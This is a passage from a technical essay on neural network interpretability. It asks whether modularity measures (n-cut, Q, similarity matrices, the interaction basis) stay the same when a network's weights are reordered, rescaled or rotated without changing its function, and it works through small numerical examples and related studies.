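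*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the idea of sparse interactions but drops this limit. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a vector from a few active features, chosen from a set that can have more features than the vector has dimensions. The method trains one autoencoder on the input of a transformer's MLP block and another on its output. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and pushes as many entries as possible of the Jacobian between the two sets of features toward zero. Only k features are active on each side at a time, so at most k² entries of the Jacobian can be nonzero.

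Reordering or rescaling the neurons inside the block doesn't affect this Jacobian, since the block still computes the same function. Rotating the block's input or output doesn't change the best achievable result either, because rotating the autoencoders to match preserves their accuracy. Stretching some directions more than others changes the reconstruction error, so it may lead to different features. The method is therefore invariant under fewer changes than the interaction basis, but it can represent features in superposition.

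*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports separate modularity scores for permutations, orthogonal transformations and general invertible transformations in image networks such as Swin and ConvNeXt.

### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

Another group of methods splits the weights themselves into parts. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) train a set of components to add up to the network's original weights, to be as simple as possible, and to let the network process any one input with only a few of them. The number of components does not have to match the number of dimensions, and Braun and colleagues suggest that the approach can find small circuits in superposition.

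Their method took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that works on somewhat larger models and was better at recovering known mechanisms in toy networks. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, this version uses rank-one matrices, each reading one direction and writing one direction. It also learns to predict which of these matrices matter on each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies the most recent version to a language model. The pieces it finds in attention layers typically span several heads, which suggests that heads, like neurons, may not be the natural parts.

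Some of the criteria behind these methods are invariant. If a ReLU layer's weight matrix is W₁ + … + Wₙ, rescaling the units by a diagonal matrix A turns each component Wᵢ into AWᵢ, and the new components add up to the new weights. The next layer's weights undo A whichever components are kept, so removing a component still has the same effect on the output. Each component's rank also stays the same. The same reasoning applies to rotations of the residual stream and to the free choice of basis inside an attention head.

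Criteria that depend on the size of the weights are less robust. If the components don't add up exactly to the original weights, the squared error between their sum and the original weights stays the same under rotations but can change under rescaling. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* also describes Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which reconstructs gradients with respect to the weights. A squared error on gradients also depends on scale, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 divides their gradients by 10.

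An invariant criterion also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. The interaction basis comes from an eigenvalue calculation, which gives the same coordinates every time unless eigenvalues coincide. Autoencoders and parameter decompositions are trained, and different random starts may lead to different parts that satisfy the criterion about equally well. A modularity score computed from those parts could vary between runs even though the network's weights don't change.

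## Which measures survive which changes of weights

Repeated training can change a score while the network stays the same. Another test requires no training. It changes the weights without changing the function and checks whether the score changes.

Klabunde and colleagues arrange the usual changes in a hierarchy, in which reordering units is a special case of rotation, which is itself a special case of an invertible linear map. Their list also includes scaling a whole layer by one positive factor, but in a ReLU layer each unit can be scaled by its own positive factor. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines this unit-by-unit rescaling for any network whose connections form a graph without loops.

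The singular value decomposition splits every invertible matrix into a rotation, a positive scaling of each coordinate and another rotation. A measure that survives all rotations and all rescalings of single units therefore survives every invertible map. Most of the derivations below and all the small numerical examples are worked out here from the definitions and have no published source.

### Reordering

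Reordering a layer's units permutes the rows and columns of its weight and similarity matrices. The groups contain the same units under new labels, and the sums in n-cut and Q have the same terms in a different order, so every measure stays the same.

The search for a partition is less reliable than the score. K-means starts from random centres, and the search of Lange and colleagues moves randomly chosen units, so two runs can end with different partitions, whether they use reordered copies of a network or the same copy.

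### Rescaling the weight graph

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and two outputs, in which each unit has one strong and one weak connection on either side:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(0.2x₁ + x₂)

y₁ = h₁ + 0.2h₂, y₂ = 0.2h₁ + h₂

The natural partition puts x₁, h₁ and y₁ in one group and the rest in the other. The edges between the groups have total weight 0.8, and each group has volume 4.8, so the n-cut is 0.333. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.167, and all n-cuts below are divided in the same way.

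Now multiply the incoming weights of h₁ by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. Its edges become 10 and 2 on the input side and 0.1 and 0.02 on the output side. The crossing edges now add up to 2.42, and the volumes are 22.62 and 6.42:

(2.42/22.62 + 2.42/6.42)/2 = 0.242

The natural partition is also no longer the best one. Grouping both inputs with h₁ and both outputs with h₂ leaves only 1.32 of edge weight between the groups and gives an n-cut of 0.203, down from 0.5 before the rescaling. No other division into two groups now has a lower n-cut, so an exact search would return this one, which separates the inputs from the outputs.

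Rescaling both units can distort the score much more. If h₁ is multiplied by 10 and h₂ by one tenth, the natural partition is back at 0.167, because the two changes balance, but the partition that groups both inputs with h₁ now has an n-cut of 0.01. By this score the network is almost perfectly clusterable, although it still computes the same function and the two groups do not match its two nearly separate tasks. With factors c and 1/c, the score is 1/(c² + 1), which approaches zero as c grows.

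The modularity score Q has the same weakness. For the natural partition, Q falls from 0.33 to 0.18 when only h₁ is rescaled by 10. The share of edge weight inside the groups stays at five sixths, but the null model predicts a larger share than before because the groups are now very unequal in volume.

Exact zeros do survive, since positive factors can't create or delete edges. Two parts of a network with no connection between them keep an n-cut of zero. But rescaling can change which edges pass a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 originally keeps the four strong connections. After h₁ is rescaled by 10, the same threshold keeps the connection from x₂ to h₁ and drops the one from h₁ to y₁, so h₁ receives both inputs but has no outgoing connections in the simplified graph.

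Even exact zeros may not survive, depending on what counts as the same function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes a further freedom in the first layer, whose weights can change in any way that has no effect on the inputs in the dataset. If a pixel is zero in every image, for instance, its weights can take any values. A missing edge can then become the strongest edge in the graph without changing any output on the data, though the network might respond differently to a new image in which that pixel is bright.

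### Rescaling the similarities

Let dᵢ be the positive factor that multiplies the activation of unit i. By the transformation rules for activations and Jacobians, the factors of both units multiply each upstream similarity and divide each downstream one:

covariance and input sensitivity: Sᵢⱼ becomes dᵢdⱼSᵢⱼ

output sensitivity and loss Hessian: Sᵢⱼ becomes Sᵢⱼ/(dᵢdⱼ)

Taking absolute values makes no difference, since the factors are positive.

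Suppose the inputs of the small network are positive and independent, each with variance 1. Both units are then always on, and the covariance, the input sensitivity and the output sensitivity between them are all 0.4. Rescaling h₁ by 10 raises the covariance and the input sensitivity to 4 and lowers the output sensitivity to 0.04.

These factors can change a grouping's Q from positive to negative. For example, if four units form two pairs, with a variance of 1 for each unit and a covariance of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between units of different pairs, grouping them by pairs gives a Q of 0.32. Rescaling one unit of each pair by 100 raises the covariance between those two units to 1,000, but their covariance with their partners rises only to 90. The Q of the same grouping drops to −0.35, which is worse than the 0 that putting all four units in one group always gives.

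Normalization cancels the scaling factors. Rescaling multiplies the diagonal entries Sᵢᵢ and Sⱼⱼ by dᵢ² and dⱼ², so it multiplies the square root of their product by dᵢdⱼ, the same factor as in the numerator. For downstream similarities, the inverse factors cancel in the same way. In the small network, the normalized similarity is 0.4/1.04, or about 0.38, before and after rescaling.

There is one small exception, because Lange and colleagues do not let the denominator fall below a small constant ε. If a unit's activations are large enough and its outgoing weights small enough, its output sensitivity can become so small that ε sets the denominator, and the unit's normalized similarity to every other unit shrinks towards zero. A small enough ε makes this unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because the rescaling factor has no upper limit.

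The measure of information sent under intervention, from the earlier discussion of ducks and shadows, also stays the same when a unit is rescaled. It depends only on which values occur together and how often, and multiplying a unit's activations by a positive number just relabels them. But if the analyst sorts continuous activations into bins, the bin edges must be multiplied by the same number.

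### Units that switch on together

Normalized similarities stay the same under any change of weights that preserves a ReLU layer's function on all possible inputs. They may change if the outputs only have to stay the same on the data. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that if two ReLU units are always on or off together, one can mix them with an invertible matrix with nonnegative entries and undo the mixing in the next layer. A group of s such units has s² free directions in its weights, compared with s from ordinary rescaling.

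Consider a network that copies two positive inputs, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), y₁ = h₁ and y₂ = h₂. On positive inputs, the following network computes the same outputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂), h₂ = ReLU(0.5x₁ + x₂)

y₁ = (4h₁ − 2h₂)/3, y₂ = (4h₂ − 2h₁)/3

If the inputs are independent and equally variable, the normalized covariance, input sensitivity and output sensitivity between the two units all rise from 0 to 0.8, and the n-cut rises from 0 to 0.33. On these inputs, the new activations are the old ones multiplied by an invertible matrix, so the product GM of the activation and sensitivity matrices has the same eigenvalues as before, and the coordinates of the interaction basis don't change.

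How much this matters in practice depends on how often units switch on together. Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect units in real networks to switch on for exactly the same inputs very often, but when units differ on only a few inputs, the same mixing changes the loss only slightly.

### Rotation

None of the four similarities between units is invariant under rotation, with or without normalization. Before absolute values are taken, each similarity is a symmetric matrix, so some rotation makes it diagonal. In those coordinates, the similarity between any two different units is zero, and Q is undefined because the total it divides by is also zero. Unless the matrix is a multiple of the identity, other rotations give nonzero similarities.

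Two independent signals make the effect easy to see. Let s₁ have variance 4 and s₂ variance 1, both with mean zero, and let a purely linear layer carry one signal in each unit to its own output. The true partition follows the signals. No edges cross it, so its n-cut is 0, and the two units have a correlation of 0. Now rotate the layer by 45 degrees and adjust the outgoing weights:

h₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2, h₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

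y₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2, y₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2

The outputs are still s₁ and s₂. All eight edges now have the same size and half of them cross the true partition, so the n-cut of that partition rises to 0.5. No other division into two groups has a lower n-cut. Each unit has variance (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so the correlation is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Even a 10-degree rotation raises the n-cut to 0.15 and the correlation to 0.25.

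The activation matrix G also changes. Its diagonal goes from 4 and 1 to 2.5 and 2.5, while its eigenvalues remain 4 and 1. Karasan uses the Schur–Horn theorem to show that, across all rotations, the largest diagonal entry of a covariance matrix ranges from the average eigenvalue to the largest one, here from 2.5 to 4. The sensitivity matrix M is the identity in both versions because each output copies one signal. GM therefore also has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and its eigenvectors point along the two signals however the layer is rotated.

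If both signals have variance 1, the rotation leaves the correlation at 0, even though each unit has become an equal mixture of the two signals. The n-cut still rises to 0.5. GM is now the identity, so all directions have the same eigenvalue and GM can't be used to identify the signals. Input and output sensitivity are 0 before and after the rotation even when the variances differ, because the weights form a rotation in both versions. So a measure may give the same score before and after rotation in one experiment, even if rotation can change it in others.

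Signals with unequal variances can still tie, because a tie depends on variance times sensitivity. If the second output were 2s₂ instead of s₂, the first signal would have a variance of 4 and a sensitivity of 1, the second would have a variance of 1 and a sensitivity of 4, and both eigenvalues of GM would be 4.

An analyst can rotate a transformer's residual stream and adjust the weights to compensate, which leaves the model's function unchanged. An n-cut or a correlation between individual channels of the stream therefore depends partly on which of these equivalent models the analyst has.

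### Shifts

Klabunde and colleagues also list translations, which add a constant to each activation. A linear layer's bias can add the constant and the next layer's bias can remove it, so the network still computes the same function. All four similarities stay the same, because covariance subtracts each unit's mean and adding a constant doesn't change a derivative.

G is computed without subtracting the mean, so a shift changes both G and the eigenvalues of GM. Bushnaq and colleagues handle biases by giving the activation vector an extra coordinate that always equals 1. With this coordinate, a shift is itself an invertible linear map, so the interaction basis is invariant to shifts too. Without it, one would have to subtract the mean first.

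### Repairs for rescaling

Measures of flatness, used in research on generalization, have the same problem. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly, and several studies found that networks at flatter minima performed better on new data. But rescaling a ReLU network changes the usual measures of flatness without changing its predictions. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2019) corrects for this by multiplying the curvature of the loss in a layer by the squared length of that layer's weights. If the weights grow by a factor of λ, the curvature falls by a factor of λ² and the squared length rises by the same factor, so the product does not change.

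They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with various starting weights and batch sizes. One version of the corrected measure had a correlation of 0.91 with the generalization error. They then rescaled the layers of every network by random factors between 5 and 25. This did not affect the corrected measures, but the uncorrected ones then correlated only very weakly with the error. An empirical relation can therefore depend on the scale the weights happen to have after training.

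This correction works when a whole layer is rescaled by one factor, but not when each unit has its own factor. Petzka and colleagues define another measure for separate factors, which combines the curvature for a single neuron's weights with the weights. They list it in a table as invariant under all linear reparameterizations, but the theorem behind it covers only multiplying weights by positive numbers, not rotations.

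For the weight graph, the simplest fix is to bring every unit to a standard scale. The algorithm of Filan and colleagues rescales each hidden unit so that its incoming weights and bias have a length of √2. This turns both versions of the small network into the same one, with incoming weights of 1.39 and 0.28, outgoing weights of 0.72 and 0.14, and an n-cut of 0.167. In deeper networks, the algorithm works from the input towards the output, moving the leftover factor into the next layer of weights at each step. The factor that reaches the last layer of weights stays there because there is no later layer to move it into. The edges in that layer may then be much larger or smaller than the others, and so have more or less effect on the n-cut.

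A repair without an arbitrary standard uses products of weights along paths. A path from an input to an output enters each hidden unit on its way once and leaves it once, so the unit's factor cancels. In the small network, the path from x₁ through h₁ to y₁ has the product 1 × 1 before rescaling and 10 × 0.1 after. To get a graph that still contains the hidden units, give each edge the sum of the absolute products over all paths that use it:

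edge from j to i = Fⱼ × |wᵢⱼ| × Bᵢ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit j to unit i, Fⱼ is the sum over all paths from the inputs to j, and Bᵢ is the sum over all paths from i to the outputs. F is 1 at the inputs and B is 1 at the outputs. One forward and one backward pass through the absolute weights compute every F and B without listing the paths. In the example, the strong edges become 1.2 and the weak ones 0.24, which gives an n-cut of 0.167 at any scale.

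This graph needs no data, but it also counts paths through units that never switch on. A version that uses data replaces Fⱼ with the standard deviation σⱼ of the source unit, the weight with the Jacobian entry Kᵢⱼ (the derivative of unit i with respect to unit j), and Bᵢ with the target's sensitivity sᵢ, the square root of its diagonal entry in M:

edge from j to i = σⱼ × average of |Kᵢⱼ| × sᵢ

Rescaling multiplies σⱼ by dⱼ, Kᵢⱼ by dᵢ/dⱼ, and sᵢ by 1/dᵢ. These factors multiply to 1, so the edge's value does not change. It estimates how much the output would change if the source moved by one standard deviation and only this connection passed the change on.

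The most similar published formula comes from pruning. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) ranks hidden units by the variance of their activation multiplied by the squared length of their outgoing weights, and proves that rescaling leaves the ranking unchanged. Rescaling multiplies each unit's variance by dᵢ², so ranking by variance alone could put the units in almost any order, depending on the factors chosen. The interaction basis graph is also similar. Its edges multiply a source coordinate by a derivative, and its coordinates are already scaled so that every target has a sensitivity of 1.

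The data-based edges also solve two of the earlier problems with idle weights. A unit with the same value on every input has a standard deviation of zero, so its outgoing edges vanish. If a unit is never on, its incoming edges vanish too, because its derivatives are zero. Weights that cancel each other are still a problem, because they keep their strong edges.

None of these repairs helps against rotation. With data-based edges, the true partition in the two-signal example has an n-cut of 0 before the 45-degree rotation and 0.50 after it, much as it does with the raw weights. Summing the signed path products over all hidden units of a linear layer gives the matrix from inputs to outputs, which no change of basis can affect, but the graph then contains no hidden units to group.

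### The measures side by side

In the table, "yes" means that no change of that kind alters the measure's value. Rotations and general invertible maps are changes of weights in a linear layer, but in a ReLU layer they are in general only changes of coordinates. The row for Jacobian sparse autoencoders covers a whole MLP block. Its first two entries concern the neurons inside the block, and the other two concern the block's input and output.

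| Measure | Reordering | Rescaling single units | Rotation | Any invertible map | Basis for the entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which weights are exactly zero | yes | yes | no | no | worked out here |
| Which weights exceed a threshold | yes | no | no | no | worked out here |
| n-cut or Q of the absolute weights | yes | no | no | no | Filan and colleagues for rescaling, the rest worked out here |
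| The same, with units at a standard scale | yes | yes | no | no | algorithm from Filan and colleagues, entries worked out here |
| n-cut or Q of path products | yes | yes | no | no | worked out here |
| n-cut or Q of Jacobian entries times source deviation and target sensitivity | yes | yes | no | no | worked out here |
| Covariance, input sensitivity, output sensitivity, loss Hessian | yes | no | no | no | worked out here |
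| The same four, normalized | yes | yes, if ε plays no part | no | no | worked out here |
| Information sent under intervention | yes | yes, if the bins move too | no | no | worked out here |
| Eigenvalues of G | yes | no | yes | no | Karasan for rotation, the rest worked out here |
| Singular value graph of Meller and Berkouk | yes | no | yes | no | worked out here |
| Jacobian sparse autoencoders, best achievable result | yes | yes | yes | no | worked out here |
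| Eigenvalues of GM | yes | yes | yes | yes | worked out here |
| Interaction basis | yes | yes | yes | yes, up to signs and unless eigenvalues are equal | Bushnaq and colleagues |

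## How much invariance a modularity measure should have

The interaction basis is invariant to more changes than any other measure in the table, but that alone doesn't make it the best. A measure that depends only on the function a network computes can't show how the network is organized.

The Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the inputs is the clearest case. Take two networks that copy two inputs, of either sign, to two outputs. The first handles each input separately:

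h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(−x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₂), h₄ = ReLU(−x₂)

y₁ = h₁ − h₂, y₂ = h₃ − h₄

The second network computes the sum and the difference of the inputs and recovers the inputs from them:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₄ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y₁ = (h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄)/2, y₂ = (h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + h₄)/2

For every input, both networks give y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂, so both have the identity matrix as their input-output Jacobian. A totally invariant measure would therefore have to give them the same score. But their lowest n-cuts for two groups, again divided by the number of groups, are 0 for the first network and 0.5 for the second. Removing h₁ and h₂ from the first network destroys y₁ and leaves y₂ intact. In the second network, removing any group of hidden units changes both outputs on some inputs.

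The dispute is therefore over which smaller class of changes a measure should survive.

The interaction basis is closer to total invariance than it may seem. If the outputs are a linear function of the last hidden layer, y = Jh, the nonzero eigenvalues of GM are also those of JGJᵀ, which is the average of yyᵀ. The coordinates of that layer are then the principal components of the output, however the network computes it, so the basis can't distinguish the two networks above. Earlier layers have a nonlinearity between their activations and the output, so the basis there can still depend on how the network is organized.

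### Two networks that agree on some inputs

A harder case arises when two networks agree only on the data. Network A is the copying network from the previous section:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂)

y₁ = h₁, y₂ = h₂

Network B adds the inputs in its first unit and subtracts the second unit afterwards:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂)

y₁ = h₁ − h₂, y₂ = h₂

If no input is ever negative, both networks output (x₁, x₂). But for the input (3, −1), A outputs (3, 0) and B outputs (2, 0). For (−1, 2), A outputs (0, 2) and B outputs (−1, 2).

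On nonnegative inputs, the two units of A are synchronized, the term that Bushnaq and colleagues use for ReLU units that are on for exactly the same inputs, so one can mix them as in the previous section. Multiplying A's incoming weights by

C = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

and its outgoing weights by C⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [0, 1]] gives B. C has no negative entries, so units that were on stay on. C⁻¹ has one, so the way back from B to A is not guaranteed. The way back works here only because x₁ is never negative.

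A continuous path also connects the two networks. Let h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + tx₂) and y₁ = h₁ − th₂. As t rises from 0 to 1, the outputs on nonnegative inputs stay the same. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) treats all weights connected by such a path as a single point. This definition depends on a set of inputs, and adding inputs can shrink the class of equivalent weights but not enlarge it. Adding (3, −1) is enough to separate A from B.

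The word "reparameterization" can hide this dependence, because people use it for different things. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) uses it only for describing the same weights in new variables, such as a length and a direction instead of separate entries. The paper uses "symmetry" for a change to different weights that give the same result. Going from A to B changes the weights and preserves the result only on some inputs.

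### Whether network B is less modular

B is less modular than A by most of the measures so far. Its lowest n-cut for two groups is 0.33, compared with 0 for A. If the inputs are independent and have equal variance, the normalized covariance, input sensitivity and output sensitivity between B's hidden units are all 0.71, compared with 0 in A.

The networks also respond differently to ablation, even on nonnegative inputs. Setting h₂ to zero destroys y₂ in both networks, but it leaves y₁ unchanged in A and turns it into x₁ + x₂ in B. Removing a unit can therefore remove one function without changing the other in A, but not always in B. On inputs such as (3, −1), x₂ also affects y₁ in B but not in A, so B may fail to keep the two tasks separate in unfamiliar conditions.

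The case for treating A and B as equally modular is that, on these data, B does nothing that A doesn't. Every unit is always on, so both hidden layers are linear. Bushnaq and colleagues hold that such a layer only passes variables on and computes nothing new. They propose choosing new coordinates for each group of synchronized units so that the group's incoming weights become the identity matrix. In B, the new coordinates are x₁ and x₂, the activations of A. On this view, B's weights hide a simple structure, and a measure that penalizes B does so because that structure is hidden.

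A defender of this view can also answer the ablation result. The activations of B are

h = x₁(1, 0) + x₂(1, 1)

Removing the part along (1, 1) leaves y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = 0, so B has a separate direction for each output. But finding such directions in the last hidden layer is not evidence of separate mechanisms. They exist whenever the outputs are a linear function of that layer and can vary independently, because each output then has a direction that changes it and leaves the others alone. The tangled network with four units has these directions too.

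The new coordinates have a similar weakness. When every unit in a layer is synchronized, they turn any incoming weights into the identity and the outgoing weights into the product of the two original matrices. The result describes the map from one side of the layer to the other, but not the layer's own organization.

This loss is harmless if we want to know which computations take place on a given dataset, but not if we want to know whether we can remove or reuse a part, or how the network will behave on other inputs. For the latter purposes, B is less modular than A, so a measure should not be invariant to the mixing that relates them.

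How often the choice matters depends on the data. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is negative half the time, A and B disagree on half of all inputs. If only a few inputs are negative, they rarely disagree. Bushnaq and colleagues define degrees of synchrony for such cases. They also extend the idea to attention heads. If two heads attend to the same positions throughout the data, they can exchange parts of their value vectors, and the output matrices can undo the exchange.

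### When representation and function come apart

*Not all solutions are created equal*, by Lukas Braun, Erin Grant and Andrew Saxe, examines when training would settle the matter by favouring one of the equivalent networks. They study networks with two linear layers, y = W₂W₁x, and describe all the weights that reach the lowest possible squared error on a dataset. They look at the hidden representation through the matrix HᵀH, where each column of H holds the hidden activations for one input. Each entry of HᵀH measures how similar the network's representations of two inputs are.

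Write X for the matrix of inputs and ‖W‖² for the sum of the squared entries of W. They divide the solutions into nested or overlapping classes:

| Solutions | What they minimize besides the training error | Do the data fix the similarities between inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | no |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | no |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | yes |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | yes |

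In the first two classes, the hidden representation can be almost anything. In one example, a network learns to place items in a hierarchy while its hidden representations of the items form the outline of an elephant. Within each of the last two classes, solutions differ only by rotations and reflections of the hidden representation, so they all have the same similarities between inputs. These similarities can still differ between the two classes for the same function.

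Networks with the same hidden representation can also compute different functions, because their second-layer weights can differ. When Braun, Grant and Saxe used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's, the result depended more on the classes of the two solutions than on whether the networks computed the same function.

They then ask what could push a network towards the more constrained classes. Good performance on new data doesn't, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. With noise of variance σ² in each input, the expected loss is

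(σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² + constant

which depends only on the overall map. Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², so the most robust solutions are exactly those with minimum representation norm.

The same reasoning favours A over B. Suppose the data are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and every weight has independent noise of variance s², small enough that all units stay on. Noise in the outgoing weights adds 2s²‖h‖² to the expected squared error, and noise in the incoming weights adds s²‖x‖²‖W₂‖². Averaged over the two inputs, the total is 20s² for A and 38s² for B, ignoring a much smaller term that is the same for both. A penalty on squared weights also favours A, because the squared weights add up to 4 in A and 6 in B, or about 5.7 in B after the best possible rescaling.

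But neither pressure selects separate units in general. Rotating a linear hidden layer changes neither the sum of squared weights nor the effect of weight noise. The two-signal network from the previous section is equally robust before and after the 45-degree rotation, although its n-cut rises from 0 to 0.5. The noise result determines the similarity between inputs, but not which unit carries which signal.

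Braun, Grant and Saxe also tested ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST. They changed the hidden activations for 1,024 images until the activations together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image. This shows that hidden activations can vary a great deal while the predicted digits stay the same, but keeping the predicted digits is a weaker condition than keeping the outputs.

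In a stricter test, they trained eight networks and changed each in four ways that preserve its outputs on the training data. Rescaling units, duplicating them, and adding units with no outgoing weights all made the networks more sensitive to weight noise, though duplication had a smaller effect because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. Changing the weights from pixels in directions that never vary in the training data did not affect sensitivity to weight noise, but it was the only change that increased sensitivity to input noise. Networks that behave alike on the data can therefore differ in their sensitivity to noise, which is a reason for a modularity measure to distinguish at least some of them.

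### Why the nonlinearity might single out units

The class could consist of the changes that the architecture allows for every input and every setting of the weights, instead of being chosen by dataset. In a ReLU layer, these are only reordering and positive rescaling, so a measure that is invariant only to these may give A and B different scores.

This choice rests on the argument that an elementwise nonlinearity gives a layer a privileged basis. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, gives this as the reason analysing individual neurons can be meaningful, but adds that features in such a layer need not line up with neurons.

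A different kind of nonlinearity shows how much depends on this. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, replaces the elementwise function with one that changes only the length of the activation vector:

f(x) = σ(‖x‖) x/‖x‖

This activation function satisfies f(Rx) = Rf(x) for every rotation R. If we write the weight matrix of a middle layer as RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are rotations and Λ is diagonal, we can therefore move the rotations into the neighbouring layers. The network still computes the same function, but each unit on one side of the middle layer now connects to only one unit on the other. Doing this to every other layer removes close to half the parameters of a deep, wide network.

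A weight graph of the new middle layer falls into separate pairs, whatever the original weights were. But the pairs are not independent, because the function f uses the length of the whole vector, so each coordinate can affect all the others without an edge between them. The units in such a network have no special status, and an n-cut computed from them would mean very little.

### Whether trained networks use their units as axes

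Although the architecture allows units to be special, training might not make use of them. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested this in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, using a convolutional network that reached 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They applied a random rotation to the first layer's values just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer, and retrained the rest. They then repeated this for each later layer in turn. Retraining could not recover the lost accuracy, and the loss grew with depth. The loss was about as large as when they replaced the same layers with random, untrained weights.

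This is strong evidence that one can't freely rotate the features of a trained ReLU network, and it agrees with the experiment by Godfrey and colleagues. It doesn't show that the original units are the best axes, because a random rotation is a very poor alternative to compare them with.

Independently trained networks also do not learn the same units. Brown and colleagues paired the units of two networks one to one to match their activations as closely as possible. The average correlation between paired units stayed almost constant as they made a residual network up to 32 times wider. In all but the narrowest networks, this correlation was higher between two random networks than between two trained ones. Freezing the same first two blocks in both networks improved the match considerably. So units matter within a network, but two training runs may distribute computation across units differently,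 and a partition found in one run need not appear in another.

The residual stream of a transformer is the reverse case, because one can rotate it without changing the function. But Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 channels had extreme activations, above 6 in absolute value.

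They also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. If features lay in random directions, the kurtosis across channels would be about 3, the value for a normal distribution. It was far higher in the trained model and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove the effect.

Elhage and colleagues then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers that read from it or write to it. These models performed essentially as well as the original, and the kurtosis in their residual streams was about 3, so the transformer doesn't need special channels. They suspect that the special channels come from Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so depends on the axes, but they did not prove it.

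A follow-up post by Caples and Neuhaus, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains how Adam differs from plain stochastic gradient descent. Rotating the parameters before training and reversing the rotation afterwards doesn't change the final model under plain gradient descent, but it does under Adam.

Extreme values in a few channels do not show that channels carry meaning. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) looked for meaning more directly in 12 language models from six families. They used one set of sentences to match each channel in one model with the most correlated channel in another, then measured the correlation of each pair on held-out sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating the activations.

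With Pythia-160M as the reference model, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original channels and 0.25 after rotation. The difference was small, but the correlation was lower after rotation in all 12 comparisons. It also fell when channels were matched to brain scans of people reading, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. For linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is, the average drop ranged from 0.018 to 0.054.

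Training seems to produce most of the original channels' advantage over rotated ones. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models at five sizes, where the models in each pair differed only in their random seed and the order of their training data. The average advantage was 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant, and 0.014 at the end.

De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match. In all 12 models, it matched every target better than the original channels did, by a wide margin except on the brain data. A single rotation fitted to all 16 linguistic tasks did about as well as separate ones, so the better axes were not specific to one task. A measure that ignores rotations of the residual stream would miss a small but real regularity. Grouping the original channels would capture it, but most of the structure that de Varda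 and colleagues could detect lies along other directions.

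## Whether the null model depends on the basis

A modularity score is hard to interpret on its own. A search for the highest Q will find groups even in a network without real modules, as *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks* (2016) points out, and an n-cut of 9 may be high for one network and low for another. Researchers therefore compare the score with a null model. If rescaling or rotating the network changes the null model, the conclusion about whether the network is modular can change even if the score doesn't.

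A null model tests the properties it randomizes and holds the rest fixed, as *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) explains for networks built from brain wiring diagrams. But the properties it holds fixed, such as the set of weights in a layer or the variance of each unit, may depend on the coordinates.

### Shuffling the weights

Filan and colleagues compare each network with copies that have the same weights in each layer, but in shuffled positions. Reordering units doesn't change this null model, but rescaling them does, because it changes the set of weights.

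In the earlier network, each hidden unit has one connection of 1 and one of 0.2 on either side. If the groups follow the strong connections, one sixth of the edge weight crosses between them. Two of the four weights in each layer cross, so a shuffle has 6 × 6 = 36 equally likely ways to choose the crossing weights. Only one of these puts as little weight between the groups as the real network does, so the result looks fairly unusual, with a probability of about 3 per cent.

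Rescaling h₁ by 10 leaves the function unchanged and the crossing share at one sixth, but the weights become 10, 2, 1 and 0.2 in the first layer and 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.02 in the second. With these weights, 8 of the 36 choices (22 per cent) do at least as well as the network, so the result no longer looks unusual. Standardising the scale of all units before shuffling would prevent this.

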